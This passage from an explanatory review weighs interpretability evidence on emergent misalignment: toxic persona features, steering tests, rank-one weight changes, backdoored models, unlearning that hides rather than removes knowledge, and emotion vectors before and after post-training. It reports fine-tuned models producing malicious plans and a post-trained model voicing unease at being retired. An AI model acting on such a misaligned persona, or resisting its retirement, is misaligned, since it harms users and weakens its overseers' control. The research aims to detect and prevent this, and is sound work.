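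Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning binds a persona formed in pre-training to the role of the assistant. In the invented network, that would mean raising k. A document about a villain adds another example of how villains talk, while a question followed by a villainous answer shows the *assistant* talking that way.

This interpretation fits the results, but the failure of the human-written documents doesn't establish it. Many of the models trained on them became too incoherent for the test to reveal much about their dispositions. At the highest learning rate, Llama gave incoherent answers about 80 per cent of the time. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from that of other properties of model-written text. Training on human-written questions and answers about the same material would help to separate them.

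### From base model to assistant

Emergent misalignment is an unusually easy case to study. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew which behaviour to look for, that the training was brief, and that a narrow set of bad examples is likely to make the relevant features stand out. A company turns a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through *post-training*, which teaches it to answer as a particular character. This process is much longer and more varied than the training Wang and colleagues studied.

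Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the emotion vectors that they had extracted from stories. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones, and measured the vectors at the colon just before the assistant's reply. For each emotion e and each kind of prompt C, the change is

d_e(C) = average reading in the post-trained model − average reading in the base model

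Post-training changed the emotion readings in similar ways on neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 across the emotions, although the changes were somewhat larger on difficult prompts. Readings for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" rose on both kinds of prompt, while those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" fell. So post-training seems to have shifted the assistant's general emotional tone rather than teaching it special reactions to distressing conversations.

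Post-training preserved much of the base model's pattern of emotions. Readings before and after correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for difficult ones. The two versions also had similar preferences among the 64 activities described earlier, except that the post-trained model showed less preference for unsafe and misaligned tasks.

The replies changed in the same direction as the readings. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version replied that it was flattered but had flaws, while the post-trained version replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. When asked how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would retire it, the base version replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The post-trained version replied that there was something unsettling in the idea, and its activations lay much further along the "brooding" vector.

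A correlation of 0.90 is not enough evidence that a disposition to brood has developed. Suppose post-training added the same vector c to the activation at every such colon, perhaps to mark that the assistant is about to speak. The reading for each emotion would then change by roughly c · v_e on every prompt, even if c had nothing to do with emotion. The fact that "brooding" and "gloomy" rose together adds little evidence, because similar emotions have similar vectors and would tend to rise or fall together anyway.

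The replies are better evidence that the change is emotional, and so is the change's growth in later layers, which reflected the tone of the coming reply in the earlier experiments. The researchers also assume that the vectors keep their meaning through post-training. They did not steer the base model by the amounts post-training added, which would have tested whether those changes are enough to produce the more sombre replies.

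Post-training may also build the assistant's whole character from what the model has already learned. Sofroniew and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues (2026), which found that the default assistant combines several character types learned in pre-training. This suggests that post-training moves a model towards one part of the range of characters it can already enact.

### Whether fine-tuning creates new features

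The methods in the persona studies favour the conclusion that fine-tuning reuses old features. A sparse autoencoder trained on a model before fine-tuning has a fixed set of directions, so it would represent any feature created by fine-tuning as a combination of old ones or miss it altogether. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison finds only existing features that have become more or less active.

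Steering gives some independent support, since adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Later layers could therefore respond to that direction before any harmful fine-tuning. This shows that misalignment did not require a new feature, although fine-tuning may also have created something new.

Each neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the same place in the base model, so researchers can compare the two without a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap compared these pairs in models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had undergone *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. The comparison also helped them develop ways to find a hidden behaviour from the weights alone. However, a network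 could combine neurons with existing functions into a new feature, so this finding does not show that every feature in the fine-tuned model came from pre-training.

The same study tested several methods of *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In tests on knowledge about cyberattacks, most of the methods similarly appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If a model stops answering questions about cyberattacks, the training may therefore have changed when the model uses the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

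### Marker or cause

Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a network. A competing interpretation of the persona results is that many of these changes together cause the misalignment, and the toxic persona feature is only a sign of it. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to write French would activate features for French, but that wouldn't show that any one of them made it write French.

In their comparison, Vetter and colleagues averaged the features' strengths over the tokens of the prompts, so the increase they found in these models came before there was a harmful reply to process. This counts against the simplest form of the rival reading, in which the feature is active because the model is processing something malicious it has already written. The features might still have been markers of a reply that the network was preparing by other means.

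The change in the weights doesn't have to be widely distributed, either. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues both cite work by Turner and colleagues (2025), who produced emergent misalignment with a very small kind of change to the weights. It alters a single weight matrix W by the product of two vectors, b and a, so that for an input x the matrix's new output is

(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x)b

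The first term is the matrix's original output. The second adds the fixed vector b, scaled by how far the input lies along the direction a. This has the same form as steering with b, except that the context sets the strength, as it does for a neuron. A trained steering vector of this kind can therefore be enough to make a model misaligned, though ordinary fine-tuning could still work through more complicated changes.

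The steering experiments on GPT-4o are good evidence that the toxic persona feature helps cause misalignment rather than just marking it. If it were only a marker, adding it to the original model should not have produced malicious plans, and subtracting it from the misaligned models should not have removed them. But both tests show only what the feature can do at a strength chosen for its effect. In Gemma 3, steering with the most effective feature produced a misalignment rate of 62 per cent, compared with 25 to 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Steering had evidently pushed the model further than fine-tuning had, or had influenced it by a different route.

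A stricter test would raise the feature in the original model only as much as fine-tuning had raised it, and only at the same tokens. The closer the misalignment rate then came to that of the fine-tuned model, the more of the misalignment the feature would explain, and other changes would have to explain the rest.

Suppressing misalignment by steering a feature is limited evidence that the feature caused it, because many interventions can suppress misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also steered misaligned models towards features that harmful fine-tuning had weakened. Adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced the misalignment rate of the Gemma 2 copy trained on medical advice from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. A lack of polite hedging probably wasn't the main reason the model had become malicious. The added feature may instead have pushed the model towards a style in which it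 rarely says anything malicious.

The features that best caused misalignment were also not always the ones that best suppressed it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that caused the most misalignment did not correct the fine-tuned copies across different fields, so fine-tuning must have made those copies misaligned at least partly through something else. Restoring a feature to its value before fine-tuning, instead of subtracting as much as possible, would better show how much of the behaviour depends on the feature's rise during fine-tuning.

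The experiment with web documents also fits the view that the features are markers rather than causes, because they became more active without producing coherent misalignment. But most of them rose less than the 200 features that harmful fine-tuning had amplified most, so the increases may have been too small to affect the replies. The early rise in GPT-4o at 5 per cent bad data could likewise reflect either a cause not yet strong enough to change the replies or a marker more sensitive than the behavioural test.

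Researchers could learn more by intervening during training instead of afterwards. Vetter and colleagues list *concept ablation* during fine-tuning among the proposed defences against emergent misalignment. It removes a chosen direction from the activations while the model trains, so the model cannot reduce its loss by using that direction. Suppose researchers ablated the toxic persona feature while training a model on bad advice about cars, then tested the model without the ablation. If the model gave bad advice about cars but was otherwise harmless, the broad misalignment seen in ordinary fine-tuning would depend on the feature. If the model became just as malicious as it does in ordinary fine-tuning, training can produce the misalignment without the feature, and the feature's usual rise might be only a marker of misalignment, not a cause.
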